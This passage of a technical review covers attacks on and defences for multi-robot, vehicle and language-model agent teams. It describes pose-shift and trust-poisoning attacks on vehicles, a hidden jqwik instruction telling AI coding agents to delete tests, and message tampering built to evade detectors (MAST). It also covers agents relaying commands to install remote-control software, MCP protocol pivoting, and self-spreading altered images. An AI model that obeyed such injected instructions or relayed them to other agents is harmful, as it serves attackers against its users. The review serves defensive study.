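| 10 false boxes, 30% off | 0.20 | 44 |
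| 10 false boxes, 45% off | 0.25 | 46 |
| 10 false boxes, 75% off | 0.21 | 46 |
| 20% chance with longer gaps, plus 5 false boxes 75% off | 0.12 | 103 |

The filter handled missing measurements well. Losing about four in five of them added only 4 cm to the spacing error. Control broke down only when nearly all were lost, and Drone 2 then hovered for long periods while the formation drifted.

False boxes did more damage with less warning. Boxes that were 30% off more than tripled the spacing error, but the filter's uncertainty hardly changed, because a Kalman filter calculates uncertainty from which measurements arrive and how reliable they are supposed to be, not from whether they are true. The false boxes also carried a confidence score 10% higher than the genuine one. A team could use rising uncertainty to detect a blinded camera, but not to detect false boxes like these.

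Boxes that were 75% off did slightly less harm than those 45% off, perhaps because the gate rejected more of them, but each setting flew only once, so the difference could be chance. The real spacing may also have been worse than the table suggests, because the error is calculated from the drones' estimated positions. A motion-capture system supplied the velocity data, which made the task easier than it would be outdoors. Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani also left out their own method for detecting compromised robots, and two drones can't form a majority to outvote a false report.

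### How vehicles share what they sense

In collaborative perception, connected vehicles exchange sensor data so that each can detect objects it can't see itself, such as a car behind a truck. They can share at three stages of processing:

- **Early fusion** shares raw laser scans. It keeps the most detail but needs the most bandwidth.
- **Intermediate fusion** shares neural features, as in the experiments by Tu and colleagues.
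- **Late fusion** shares only the detected objects, usually as boxes with positions. It needs the least bandwidth and loses the most detail.

The fusion stage also determines what an attacker has to fake. In late fusion, the attacker only has to report a box in the wrong place. In early fusion, it has to fabricate a plausible laser scan. Intermediate fusion is harder still to attack, because the false features must produce the intended box after the receiving vehicle combines them with genuine ones.

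Many earlier attacks inserted cars that didn't exist or erased cars that did, creating the large disagreements that defences look for. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack that instead shifts the reported pose (position and orientation) of a real car by at most 0.5 m in any frame, so the false bounding box largely overlaps the true one. In a "move-in" attack, a car in the next lane seems to be entering the victim's lane, so the victim brakes unnecessarily. In a "move-out" attack, a car that is blocking the lane seems to be outside it, so the victim brakes too late.

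The attacker controls one vehicle with a valid identity, so checking who sent a message doesn't help. The attacker also has white-box access to the perception model, which is realistic where all vehicles run the same model, but doesn't know the victim's tracking, prediction or planning software and can't see the other vehicles' current data.

In every frame, the attacker predicts how the traffic will move and picks a false position for the target car that would bring its predicted path close to the victim. It then computes the features the car would produce at that position. The honest vehicles' features still show the car in its true place, so the attacker amplifies its own features, usually by a factor of two to three, and a small neural network corrects the result. This takes 36 milliseconds, which is fast enough to finish between the vehicles' data exchanges, which happen every 50 to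 100 milliseconds.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on fusion models published between 2020 and 2024. They first tried single frames with shifts of up to 2 m. They counted the attack as a success if the detected box and the attacker's intended box overlapped by more than half of their combined area. It succeeded in 75% to 94% of simulated cases, depending on the model, and in 76% of cases built from real recordings.

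They then attacked three frames under the 0.5 m limit and passed the results to a tracker, which links detections over time, and a predictor, which forecasts two seconds ahead. They counted a case as dangerous if the target car's predicted path came within 3 m of the victim.

| Attacker's access to the victim's predictor | Dangerous cases, simulated | Dangerous cases, real recordings |
|---|---|---|
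| Full access | 25–46% | 11% |
| Can only query it | 19–28% | 7% |
| None, and optimises on a different predictor | 38–50% | 9% |

The attack seems to do most of its damage in the tracker, which would explain why it doesn't need access to the predictor. A shift of 0.5 m per frame added up to about 1.4 m of tracking error, which led to an average prediction error of 3 to 5 m. The much lower rates on real recordings are rough estimates, since they correspond to only three to five cases each.

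Recorded traffic can't react to a false prediction, so Zhang et al. also ran a simulation in which the victim drove itself. Move-in attacks caused needless braking on 9 of 12 clear roads, and the victim lost about half its speed within a second on average. Move-out attacks delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases, cutting the time left before a collision from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5, and some runs ended in a crash. These rates may not be stable, since the victim didn't always brake when the simulation was rerun on roads that the attacker's search had marked as vulnerable. Zhang et al. didn't test newer systems that use a single network for the whole driving task.

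### How a small shift becomes a large error

Predictors magnify small position errors because they extrapolate velocity. Suppose a tracker calculates velocity from the last two frames, 0.1 seconds apart. If an attacker shifts a car's measured position sideways by 0.2 m between these frames, the car seems to be moving sideways at 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 m/s. Over three seconds, this false velocity shifts the car's predicted position by 6 m, which is more than the width of a lane.

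Real trackers reduce this effect by smoothing. For example, a tracker might compute the difference $r$ between each measured position and its predicted position, then add half of $r$ to its position estimate and a tenth of $r/0.1$ to its velocity estimate. After a single 0.2 m shift, the position estimate is off by 0.1 m and the velocity estimate by 0.2 m/s, so the three-second forecast is off by 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.7 m. If the next two frames are unaltered, the forecast error falls to 0.3 m and then to less than 0.1 m. Zhang and colleagues describe a failed attack of this kind, in which the tracker smoothed out almost all of a very small shift.

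A slow, consistent drift is harder to smooth away. If the attacker increases the shift by 0.05 m in each of ten frames, to a total of 0.5 m, the same tracker has a velocity error of about 0.47 m/s and its three-second forecast is off by 1.9 m. But $r$ never exceeds about 0.07 m, because the tracker's predictions have started to follow the drift. The single shift produced a larger $r$, 0.2 m, but a smaller final error.

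A gate that rejects sudden jumps would therefore miss this attack. Tightening the gate wouldn't help much, since a car that is really starting to change lanes produces similar measurements. To catch the drift, the victim has to compare the car's reported position with evidence the attacker doesn't control, such as the victim's own laser scan.

### Checking against the vehicle's own view

CAD, a defence from 2024, makes this kind of comparison. Each vehicle maps areas as free, occupied or unknown, and the vehicles exchange these maps. A detection in an area that the receiving vehicle has mapped as free raises an alarm. In areas that vehicle's sensors can't cover, CAD relies on agreement among the other vehicles.

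Zhang and colleagues set each defence to give false alarms in 5% of clean cases. In simulation, CAD detected 47% to 73% of the larger single-frame shifts, but only 5% to 13% of the driving attacks limited to 0.5 m. Two defences that compare vehicles' complete feature maps detected attacks only slightly more often than they gave false alarms. A map has about 140,000 locations and the attack changes less than 0.3% of them, so the change is too small to stand out when whole maps are compared.

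Zhang et al.'s own defence, PoseGuard, checks individual objects instead. It selects objects that could affect the vehicle's planned path and compares their shared positions with what the vehicle's own sensors show. If the positions differ, it compares the vehicles' features in the small area around the object. This takes less than 5 milliseconds and caught 58% to 84% of driving attacks in simulation and about half of those on real recordings.

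PoseGuard mainly detects the attacker's amplification. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the amplification and the correcting network, PoseGuard caught only 9% to 15% of simulated single-frame attacks, and 42% to 68% of these attacks still succeeded. An attacker who knows about the defence could accept the lower success rate and usually escape detection.

### Agreement among sampled vehicles

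An older approach looks for a group of teammates that is free of attackers. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ROBOSAC, in which a vehicle first runs detection on its own data alone. It then adds data from a few randomly chosen teammates and compares the new detections with its own. If the two are similar enough, it uses the combined result. Otherwise it tries another group, and if no group passes within a set number of tries, it relies on its own detections.

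If a fraction $\eta$ of the teammates are attackers and the vehicle wants $s$ honest ones, the number of tries needed to find such a group with probability $p$ is

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left[1-(1-\eta)^s\right]} \right\rceil.$$

With one attacker among five teammates, groups of three and $p$ = 0.99, the formula gives seven tries. It slightly overestimates the chance of success for small teams because it treats the choice of each teammate as independent, which gives each try a 51% chance. The actual chance is 40%, since only 4 of the 10 possible groups of three leave out the attacker. The measured success rates, 45% with one try and 77% with three, fit 40% better.

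In that setting, the vehicle's detection precision was 63.5 (out of 100) when it worked alone and 39.7 when it trusted all its teammates. ROBOSAC raised it to 77.3, close to the 81.3 it would have reached with five honest teammates. ROBOSAC also needs no examples of the attack. Retraining the model on one type of attack gave a precision of 75.6 against that type but 43.2 against another, whereas ROBOSAC scored 77.9 and 74.5 against the same two attacks.

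The main drawback is computing time. Each try took 27 milliseconds on a 2020 graphics card, so seven tries barely fit between frames 200 milliseconds apart. Zhang and colleagues assume a gap of 50 to 100 milliseconds, which would leave time for only one to three. A vehicle that keeps the same teammates can save time by remembering which ones passed.

ROBOSAC assumes that the vehicle's own view is reliable, that the share of attackers stays fixed, and that an attack visibly changes the detections. Li, Fang and colleagues warned that future attackers might find dangerous changes too subtle for ROBOSAC to detect, though they knew of none at the time. *Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2025) still called robustness to attack under-explored.

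Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, found that the defense ROBOSAC stopped every crude attack in their simulated tests but only 12% to 23% of more carefully targeted attacks, most of which added or removed a single object. Zhang and colleagues report that ROBOSAC's detection rate for small pose shifts was at most 5%.

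### When any vehicle may lie

An attacker can make a vehicle's own view unreliable by shining false laser signals into its sensor. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the previous frame as the reference. The similarity score for two frames is the number of matching objects divided by the number of distinct objects across both. Consecutive frames without an attack scored about 0.8, and attacked frames rarely scored above 0.3. A score below 0.35 triggers a search for the attackers.

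The method splits the vehicles into two groups, combines the data within each group and compares each result with the last good frame. If there are $k$ attackers and the split is random, a given group is free of them only if all $k$ land in the other group, which has a probability of $2^{-k}$. The share of checks that vehicles pass, $\eta$ (a different quantity from ROBOSAC's attacker share), therefore gives an estimate of the number of attackers:

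$$k \approx \log_2(1/\eta).$$

For example, if a quarter of the checks pass, the estimate is two attackers. The method also uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each vehicle is honest. In later frames, it puts the vehicles least likely to be honest in one group and the rest in the other. Yu and colleagues prove that the estimate still converges to the true number of attackers if every group containing an attacker fails its check.

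With five vehicles, this took an average of 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC. It usually found all the attackers within about four frames. When two of the five vehicles were malicious, it wrongly excluded 6% of the honest ones. In one test with two attackers, detection precision rose from 17.0 to 68.9. It was 80.7 without an attack and 56.4 for a single vehicle.

Larger groups take much longer to sort out. At the dataset's five frames per second, 15 vehicles take about 100 frames (20 seconds) and 20 vehicles take up to 500 (100 seconds). Until then, the method uses data only from vehicles that have passed at least one check, which limits the harm but leaves out some useful data. The method assumes that the first frame is correct, that the attackers stay the same and that at least one vehicle is honest.

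Yu et al. accept that they will miss attacks that barely change the detections, arguing that such attacks do no serious harm. But Zhang et al. found that shifting one car by half a metre can make the victim brake, even though the list of objects stays almost the same. Comparing each frame with the previous one is especially weak against slow drift, because each accepted frame carries a little of the error into the next comparison. Yu et al. tested only attacks that distort much of the scene.

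### Areas that only one vehicle can see

All these comparisons need a second source of evidence. If only one vehicle can see a stretch of road, no other source can confirm or contradict its report. Ignoring every unconfirmed report would be safer, but it would lose the main benefit of sharing.

Tao and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this problem. The attacker uses the data that vehicles exchange, including CAD's maps, to find places where the vehicles' views don't overlap or are uncertain, and puts false objects there. CAD stopped 84% of false objects from an earlier attack but only 32% from this one. It still stopped 78% of attempts to remove real objects.

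Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks in blind spots do less harm because the hidden objects are usually far away, and they give an example in which the nearest error was more than 20 m from the victim. Hidden objects may be far away in most traffic, but a car about to pull out of a side road can be both hidden and close.

Defences can also cause harm by excluding an honest vehicle. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) recommends consistency checks between agents as a core requirement. But in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed how to turn such checks against honest vehicles without sending false messages. They designed physical objects that a laser-based detector recognises as a car from the side but tends to miss from behind. All the vehicles report honestly, but the one behind the object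 reports no car while the others report one, so the defence flags the vehicle that disagrees.

In simulation, one of these objects made a 2025 defence called MATE distrust the targeted vehicle in 88% of scenarios, compared with 13% when the object was an ordinary car. On real recordings, the figures were 55% and 28%. Detection precision fell by up to 6 points across the benchmark. Excluding the targeted vehicle from every frame would lower it by 5 to 11 points, with the largest drop where that vehicle can detect things the others can't. Liu and colleagues designed the objects with full knowledge of the perception model and the defence, and tested simplified full-size versions only with stationary vehicles.

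ROBOSAC mostly withstood this attack because it compares whole scenes, and a disagreement about one object hardly changes the result. ROBOSAC misses small pose shifts for the same reason. A more sensitive check would catch more false reports, but it would also give an attacker more ways to discredit an honest vehicle.

As a partial remedy, Liu et al. let each vehicle run the defence on its own data and mark doubtful areas as uncertain. Other vehicles then ignore those areas when judging whether to trust that vehicle. This cut the attack's success rate by between 35% and 100%, depending on the defence and the object. However, a malicious vehicle can also mark an area as uncertain to withhold what it sees there without losing trust. If no other vehicle can see that area, a hazard there may go unreported.

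## Misleading text and images in teams of language-model agents

A connected vehicle can check a neighbour's report against its own laser scan, but a language-model agent usually has no such independent sensor. It learns about the world by reading web pages, files, images and tool outputs, and it receives its instructions through the same channel.

### Reading as perception

A language model processes its whole input as one sequence. This includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a web page the agent has just opened and messages from other agents. Models that accept images convert them into numbers and add those to the sequence. A web page gives a language-model agent information about its environment, as a camera frame does for a robot, but it can also contain sentences that look exactly like instructions. Developers can label the source of each part of the input,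 but nothing guarantees that the model will take the labels into account.

Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) says this mixture of instructions and data makes agents vulnerable to prompt injection, and describes a case involving the testing library jqwik. The library's output contained an instruction for AI coding agents to delete tests written with jqwik, and special characters hid the text from human viewers. It is unclear whether any agent obeyed, but an agent that ran the tests would have read the instruction, so even running a program can expose an agent to manipulated input.

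### How a summary turns a claim into an order

Suppose a user asks three agents to book the cheapest room for a meeting of 12 people. A reader agent browses the web, a planner decides what to do, and an executor makes the booking. A community centre's page lists a small room for £40 and a hall for £90. Someone has added a sentence telling booking assistants to reserve the hall for every group.

The reader summarises the page as "Small room £40, hall £90. Groups must book the hall." The planner sees only this summary from another agent, which presents a stranger's request as a rule, so it tells the executor to book the hall. The executor takes orders from the planner and has no reason to refuse this one, so the user pays £50 too much.

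The reader agent's only real mistake was reporting that groups must book the hall without saying that this came from the page. If it had reported that the page included an instruction for assistants to reserve the hall but also offered the small room, the planner could have judged the request for itself. The executor, the only agent that can spend money, has the least information about where the order came from.

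Checking the booking against the user's original request might catch the planted instruction, because the hall isn't the cheapest room. It wouldn't catch a false claim that the small room was closed for repairs, and even a careful summary would include that claim.

### Attacks on images, messages and reasoning

*Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks at different points in a team of agents that answers questions about images. A master agent planned the work and assigned parts of it to six specialists, one each for image understanding, the attributes of people, object detection, image conversion, image segmentation and coding. The specialists had 13 tools between them, and the team had a shared memory. The test used 5,984 image-question pairs.

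The attack framework, called HAM3, has three layers:

- **Perception:** the attacker alters the image, the text that comes with it, or both.
- **Communication:** the attacker impersonates an agent, falsifies shared memory, gives several agents the same false assumption, or makes agents wait for one another.
- **Reasoning:** the attacker inserts misleading steps into an agent's written reasoning, replaces its tools with fakes, or changes its assigned role.

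Zhou et al. ran the team with three methods: ReAct, in which an agent alternates between reasoning and acting; Plan-and-Solve, in which it writes a plan and then carries it out; and Reflexion, in which it reviews its own attempts and tries again. The table gives the success rate of the strongest attack at each layer for the smallest model and for GPT-4o. An attack could succeed only on questions the team had answered correctly without it.

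| Way of working and model | Perception | Communication | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.8% | 65.0% | 78.3% |
| ReAct, GPT-4o | 43.2% | 49.0% | 65.0% |
| Plan-and-Solve, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.8% | 71.8% | 69.5% |
| Plan-and-Solve, GPT-4o | 38.7% | 41.8% | 48.7% |
| Reflexion, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.2% | 56.7% | 62.2% |
| Reflexion, GPT-4o | 43.0% | 43.0% | 52.2% |

With ReAct, the team answered an average of only 59% of the questions correctly without an attack. That fell to 29% under perception attacks, 28% under communication attacks and 24% under reasoning attacks. Some right answers would probably also have become wrong if the team had answered the questions again without an attack. Zhou et al. try to account for this by separately counting the models' own hallucinations, which they put at 3.5% to 8.5%.

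Reasoning attacks usually did the most damage, but they also need the most access. An attacker must already be inside the system to write into an agent's reasoning, whereas anyone who can publish an image might manage a perception attack. The higher success rates of reasoning attacks therefore don't make them the greater practical risk.

Altering the image and the text together was the strongest perception attack in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and way of working. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the image shows a woman riding an elephant and the user asks which animal it is. The attack edits the image and changes the question to ask the colour of the woman's horse, and the team answers that the horse is brown. This answer is wrong for the original question but may be right for the altered question and image that the agents received. In such cases, the success rate measures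 the attacker's control over the input more than any weakness in the team.

### When teammates can correct a misread image

Zhou and colleagues argue that perception attacks succeed less often because the team can sometimes correct the error. The specialists have different tools, so a false caption that misleads the image-understanding agent may not affect the object detector. If the two reports conflict, the master agent can look again.

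This explanation is plausible, but the main experiments don't test it directly. A direct test would check whether a single agent given the same altered images makes more mistakes than the team. Perception attacks might also succeed less often because they act further from the final answer.

The errors suggest that repair has limits. In 58.8% of failures under perception attacks, several agents gave the same or compatible wrong answers, and in 40.9% the error stayed with one agent. Under communication attacks, the split was almost even, at 49.8% and 48.6%. All the specialists work from the same altered image, so if it fools several of them, comparing their answers will only make the team more confident in the error.

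The study tested GPT-4o, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, GLM-4V-Plus and o1-mini, all of which date from 2024 or early 2025. In the table, the strongest attack succeeded 8 to 30 percentage points less often against GPT-4o than against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. More capable models may resist attacks even better, but the study gives no results for models released in 2026.

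### Agents that wait for one another in a circle

HAM3's blocking attack works without false facts. The attacker adds text to the agents' prompts that makes them more likely to hold back until a colleague has replied. If the object detector waits for the segmentation agent, the segmentation agent waits for the image-understanding agent, and the image-understanding agent waits for the object detector, none of them will ever start. In the communication graph, the waiting forms a cycle:

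$$A_i \to A_j \to A_k \to A_i.$$

Each agent's choice looks reasonable, since it often makes sense to wait for another agent's result. A lone agent can also get stuck, but not by waiting for another agent.

Blocking succeeded in 71.8% of cases against the smallest model with Plan-and-Solve, more than any other attack, including those on reasoning. Falsifying shared memory succeeded in 62.5% of cases, and giving several agents the same false assumption succeeded in 56.2%. Zhou and colleagues argue that blocking works better because a team can often outvote or cross-check a false message, but has nothing to check if the agent with the right expertise never answers. Plan-and-Solve may be especially vulnerable because later steps of a plan depend on earlier ones.

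GPT-4o was much harder to block. With Plan-and-Solve, the attack's success rate fell to 41.5%, about the same as for falsified memory. With Reflexion, it was 36.2%, lower than the 43.0% for an impersonated agent. The small model's tendency to follow a planted request to wait seems to explain a good part of the attack's success.

### Rewriting the messages that reach one agent

HAM3 mostly changes the material agents are given, but an attacker can also change the messages they send each other without altering the agents themselves. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who intercepts every message to one chosen agent. The attacker knows the team's task but not its structure or which models it uses, and can't interfere with the other agents, their tools or the messages between them.

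The attacker uses its own language model to read each intercepted message, judge how far earlier attempts have moved the team towards the attacker's goal, and write a new instruction that suits the victim's role. The victim then passes the effects on in its own messages, which the attacker doesn't need to alter.

He et al. tested teams that ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in two common software frameworks. In some tests, the goal was to make the team refuse its task. In others, it was to make the team shift its answer to a multiple-choice question by four letters, such as from A to E, or add an unwanted function to a program that would list the names of the user's files. The table gives success rates for one of the frameworks.

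| Attacker's goal | Chain | Tree | Everyone connected | Random connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letter, biology questions | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Unwanted function, programming tasks | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| Refusal, biology questions | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |
| Refusal, programming tasks | 86.5% | 83.9% | 87.3% | 84.9% |

The victim was the middle agent in a chain of three, so the last agent received messages only from the victim and had no other account to compare. When all the agents were connected, the others could still exchange the correct answer, and the wrong letter succeeded less than half as often. Those connections did not hinder the extra function in the same way, because it left the rest of the program working and gave the other agents little reason to object.

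The attack almost certainly caused these effects, because the exam questions only have options A to D and a team would hardly ever answer E to H by accident. But such an answer would also be obvious to the user, so the results are better evidence of how much control an attacker can gain through one agent's incoming messages than of how long the attack would go unnoticed.

### Small changes over several rounds

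*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAST, a method for an attacker who controls some of the links between agents. The attacker can read and edit messages on those links before sending them on, but can't change any agent's memory or role. To make the changes harder to notice, MAST spreads a series of small edits over several rounds of discussion instead of making one large one.

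A trained language model plans the attack. Given the team's task, it chooses an overall goal, such as a particular flaw in the final product. In each round, it either picks an agent to mislead and a way to edit that agent's messages, or leaves the messages unchanged. To train this model, Yan et al. simulated many possible sequences of edits, estimated how much each step would harm the team's result, and adjusted the model to prefer the more harmful of two options.

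Every edited message has to stay similar to the original by two measures. Both use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The embedding of the whole edited message must have a similarity above 0.92 to the original. MAST also compares the subjects, the predicates (roughly, the verbs) and the objects of the two messages, and the average similarity must be at least 0.80:

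$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(c_{\text{subject}} + c_{\text{predicate}} + c_{\text{object}}\right) \ge 0.80.$$

This average allows the predicate's similarity to fall to 0.40 if the subject and object don't change, because their similarities are then 1. Suppose one agent writes that "the parser rejects empty files" and the attacker changes "rejects" to "accepts". This edit might well pass, because opposites tend to appear in similar contexts and so have fairly similar embeddings. In a long message, one changed word would also have little effect on the overall embedding. The similarity limits replace the cap $\epsilon$ on numerical perturbations, but a text can stay within them and still mean the opposite of the original.

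Yan et al. tested MAST on teams of agents running on Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model. The same model served as a detector that checked every message for anything malicious, irrelevant to the task or out of character for its sender, but not for whether it was true. MAST reached its goal in 72% to 95% of cases, with a stealth score of 68 to 83 out of 100, where a higher score means the detector caught less. The attack by He et al. scored only 12 to 49 for stealth in the same tests, probably because an instruction to refuse a task or change an answer stands out.

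Removing the limit on subject, predicate and object cut the stealth score by 20 to 25 points, and removing the whole-message limit cut it by 11 to 16. Neither change affected the success rate by more than 5 points. Training had a much larger effect on success, since the attack worked in only 32% to 36% of cases without it. A trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also planned better attacks than GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro did without this training, so an attacker wouldn't need a leading model.

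MAST's success rates are high partly because it could choose goals that the team was likely to accept, whereas the attack by He and colleagues had to produce a fixed result. The stealth scores are hard to interpret on their own because the main results don't include the detector's false-alarm rate on genuine messages.

### Do agents trust other agents too much?

Tampering works only if the receiving agent believes the messages it receives. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that models obey other agents more readily than they obey people or documents. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as agents that could run commands on a test computer. The model versions dated from November 2024 to July 2025.

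The attacker tried to take control of a computer by getting the agent to install a program. The request came from a user, from hidden text in a document, or from another agent that had read such a document. Seventeen of the 18 models complied when the request came from the user, 15 when it came from the document, and all 18 when it came from the other agent. Lupinacci et al. conclude that models treat fellow agents as inherently trustworthy.

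These totals leave out a lot of variation. The request had six versions, each run up to three times, and a model counted as vulnerable if it complied even once. The detailed results also show which versions worked on which model, allowing a finer comparison.

| Source of the request | Models that complied at least once | Combinations of model and request that worked |
|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 | about 74% |
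| Document | 15 of 18 | about 58% |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 | about 81% |

By this measure, models overall complied about as often with another agent as with a user, and several complied less often with the agent. The difference is large for the most cautious models. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 complied in 6 of their 24 combinations when a user asked, 2 when the request was in a document and 18 when it came from another agent.

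But the requests also differed in wording. Those from users and documents contained suspicious language, such as odd spellings, urgent capitals and orders not to ask for confirmation. The other agent removed this language and sent only the command. The cautious models may have refused because of the wording. The agents also had different standing instructions. An agent that took requests from another agent had been told that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations, which comes close to an order to comply.

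Lupinacci et al. got the opposite result in another test, where they gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a tool that could only test a network connection. The attack still succeeded against all three models when it came from a user or a document, but against none when it came from another agent. The receiving agent picked out the network address it needed and ignored the rest. With a more flexible tool, which could search for files and run other programs, all three obeyed the other agent. Compliance therefore depended on the tool and the form of the request as well as on the sender.

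HAM3 doesn't suggest that agents especially trust their peers either. Impersonating an agent succeeded slightly less often than altering the image and text in 14 of 15 combinations of model and way of working. This comparison is also imperfect, because the altered image reached every agent and the attack could rewrite the question.

A fair test of whether a model trusts its peers more would send the same words to the same agent, with the same standing instructions and tools, and change only the name of the sender. Until someone does this, the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that passing a request through another agent can remove the signs that would have made a model refuse. This is dangerous whether or not the model trusts its peers more. In the room-booking case, the reader removed such signs when it turned a stranger's odd request into a plain rule.

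### Instructions that cross between deployed systems

In October 2026, news outlets reported that similar handovers had worked in systems that organisations use. Independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had tested agents connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that links AI applications to tools and data. According to the French article *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government acknowledged vulnerabilities over five months.

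In what Mohiuddin calls protocol pivoting, an attacker sends a malicious instruction to a minor agent, such as one that translates text or analyses data. Such agents often have weak filters or none. The agent passes the instruction on as an ordinary task, possibly through a different protocol, such as Google's Agent2Agent. The next agent accepts it because it comes from inside the organisation, and may be able to reach internal services that the attacker can't. Each protocol checks what enters through it, but information about who authorised a task is often lost when the task moves from one protocol to another. As Infobae points out, every agent in the chain may be working as designed, so there may be no obvious sign of an attack.

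The press reports describe demonstrations without naming the models or giving success rates, so they can't show how often a deployed agent would pass on such an instruction. The severity ratings don't measure this either. Google's flaw scored 8 out of 10, but it was a conventional software error in which a tool that connects agents to databases followed web redirects to internal addresses without checking them. Google fixed it by blocking unsafe addresses. Rapid7's flaw, which the company fixed in September, scored only 2.7.

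According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec, who has also studied attacks on MCP, disagrees that protocol pivoting is a new type of attack and considers it essentially a form of prompt injection. That seems right about how the attack begins, since an agent must first mistake malicious content for a task. The handover still matters for defence, because the last agent might have refused the same request if the attacker had sent it directly. A filter at the point of entry does not protect an agent further along the chain that accepts any request from another agent in the team.

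## How false beliefs and instructions spread through many agents

An attacker who needs only one agent to act, such as the executor in the room-booking case, can succeed with a short chain of handovers. To reach hundreds of agents, an attacker needs content that reproduces as the agents that receive it spread it to others.

To spread a false claim or an instruction, an agent must first believe the claim or follow the instruction. It must then keep the content until it next communicates, which may be long after the original conversation has ended. Finally, it must pass on enough for the next agent to do the same. If each step succeeds half the time, only one contact in eight produces another spreader, so each spreader has to meet more than eight agents for the content to keep spreading. Researchers call these spreaders "infected", a term borrowed from epidemiology.

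### One altered image among paired agents

In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu and colleagues modelled how one altered image could spread through a simulated population of up to a million agents. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that accepts images. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) studies a defence in the same kind of system. Each agent has an album of images. In every round, the agents form random pairs, with one questioner and one answerer in each. The questioner writes a short plan, which retrieval software uses to pick an image from the questioner's album. The questioner asks about that image, and the answerer replies and saves the image in its own album.

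The attacker puts one altered image into one agent's album. The alteration makes the retrieval software pick the image repeatedly and makes the model behave harmfully when it receives the image. Every agent that receives a copy while answering can spread it when its turn comes to ask. The software copies the image automatically, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade any agent to do so.

Let $p$ be the share of infected agents, $\beta$ the chance that an infected questioner infects a clean answerer, and $\gamma$ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. A clean agent is the answerer half the time, and its partner is infected with probability $p$. Clean agents make up a share $1-p$ of the population, so

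$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{\beta p(1-p)}{2} - \gamma p = p\left[\frac{\beta(1-p)}{2} - \gamma\right].$$

When few agents are infected, $1-p$ is close to 1 and the bracket is close to $\beta/2 - \gamma$. The infection therefore grows if $\beta > 2\gamma$ and otherwise dies out. Growth stops when the bracket reaches zero, at

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{2\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.8, $\gamma$ is 0.1 and one agent in 1,000 is infected at the start. The equation gives an infected share of about 10% after 16 rounds, which eventually levels off at 1 - 0.2/0.8 = 75%. Ma and colleagues write the model as a change from one round to the next. Infection spreads slightly more slowly in this version because newly infected agents can't infect anyone until the following round. The share is only 1.4% after ten rounds, so an early check could easily miss the outbreak. It reaches 6% after 16 rounds, 10% after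 18 and 64% after 30.

Halving $\beta$ to 0.4 would slow the early growth from 30% to 10% per round, but half the agents would still end up infected. To stop the spread, a defence would have to lower $\beta$ below 0.2 or raise $\gamma$ above 0.4.

The equation describes averages over many agents, but a single infected agent may recover before it infects anyone. In the example, an infected agent stays infected each round with probability 0.9 and infects a partner with probability 0.4. If these events are independent, the chance $q$ that the infection dies out early satisfies $q = (0.1 + 0.9q)(0.6 + 0.4q)$, which gives $q = 1/6$.

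Random pairing also leaves out which agents can communicate with each other. In a pipeline, content advances only one agent at a time, whereas a supervisor can send it to every worker at once. Content in a shared memory can spread without any agents meeting. The model also gives every agent the same $\beta$ and assumes that copies don't change. Both assumptions are reasonable for an image that software copies exactly, but much less so for an idea that agents retell in their own words.

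### Removing the image before it spreads

One earlier defence spread a "cure", a second image that agents retrieve even more readily than the altered one. The cure suppresses the harmful behaviour, but agents then keep retrieving it rather than images that suit their conversations. Ma and colleagues instead try to find and delete the altered image, which amounts to raising $\gamma$.

One defence has an agent simulate several future chats before each real one, playing different characters. A clean agent retrieves varied images across these simulations, while an infected agent tends to retrieve the same one. The defence measures this variety as entropy, which is 3 bits if the agent retrieves eight different images in eight chats and zero if it retrieves the same image every time. It treats the agent as infected if both this entropy and the variety of the simulated text fall below thresholds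 set from clean runs.

If the simulated chats have changed sharply since the previous check, the infection is probably recent, and the defence restores an earlier version of the album. Otherwise, the defence repeatedly splits the album and tests the parts until it finds the altered image. The defence reduced the peak share of infected agents from over 95% to below 5.47%. It needs no retraining, but the simulated chats take extra computing time. An attacker who knew about the check might evade it by planting several images that agents retrieve in different situations.

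### Ideas that spread by conversation

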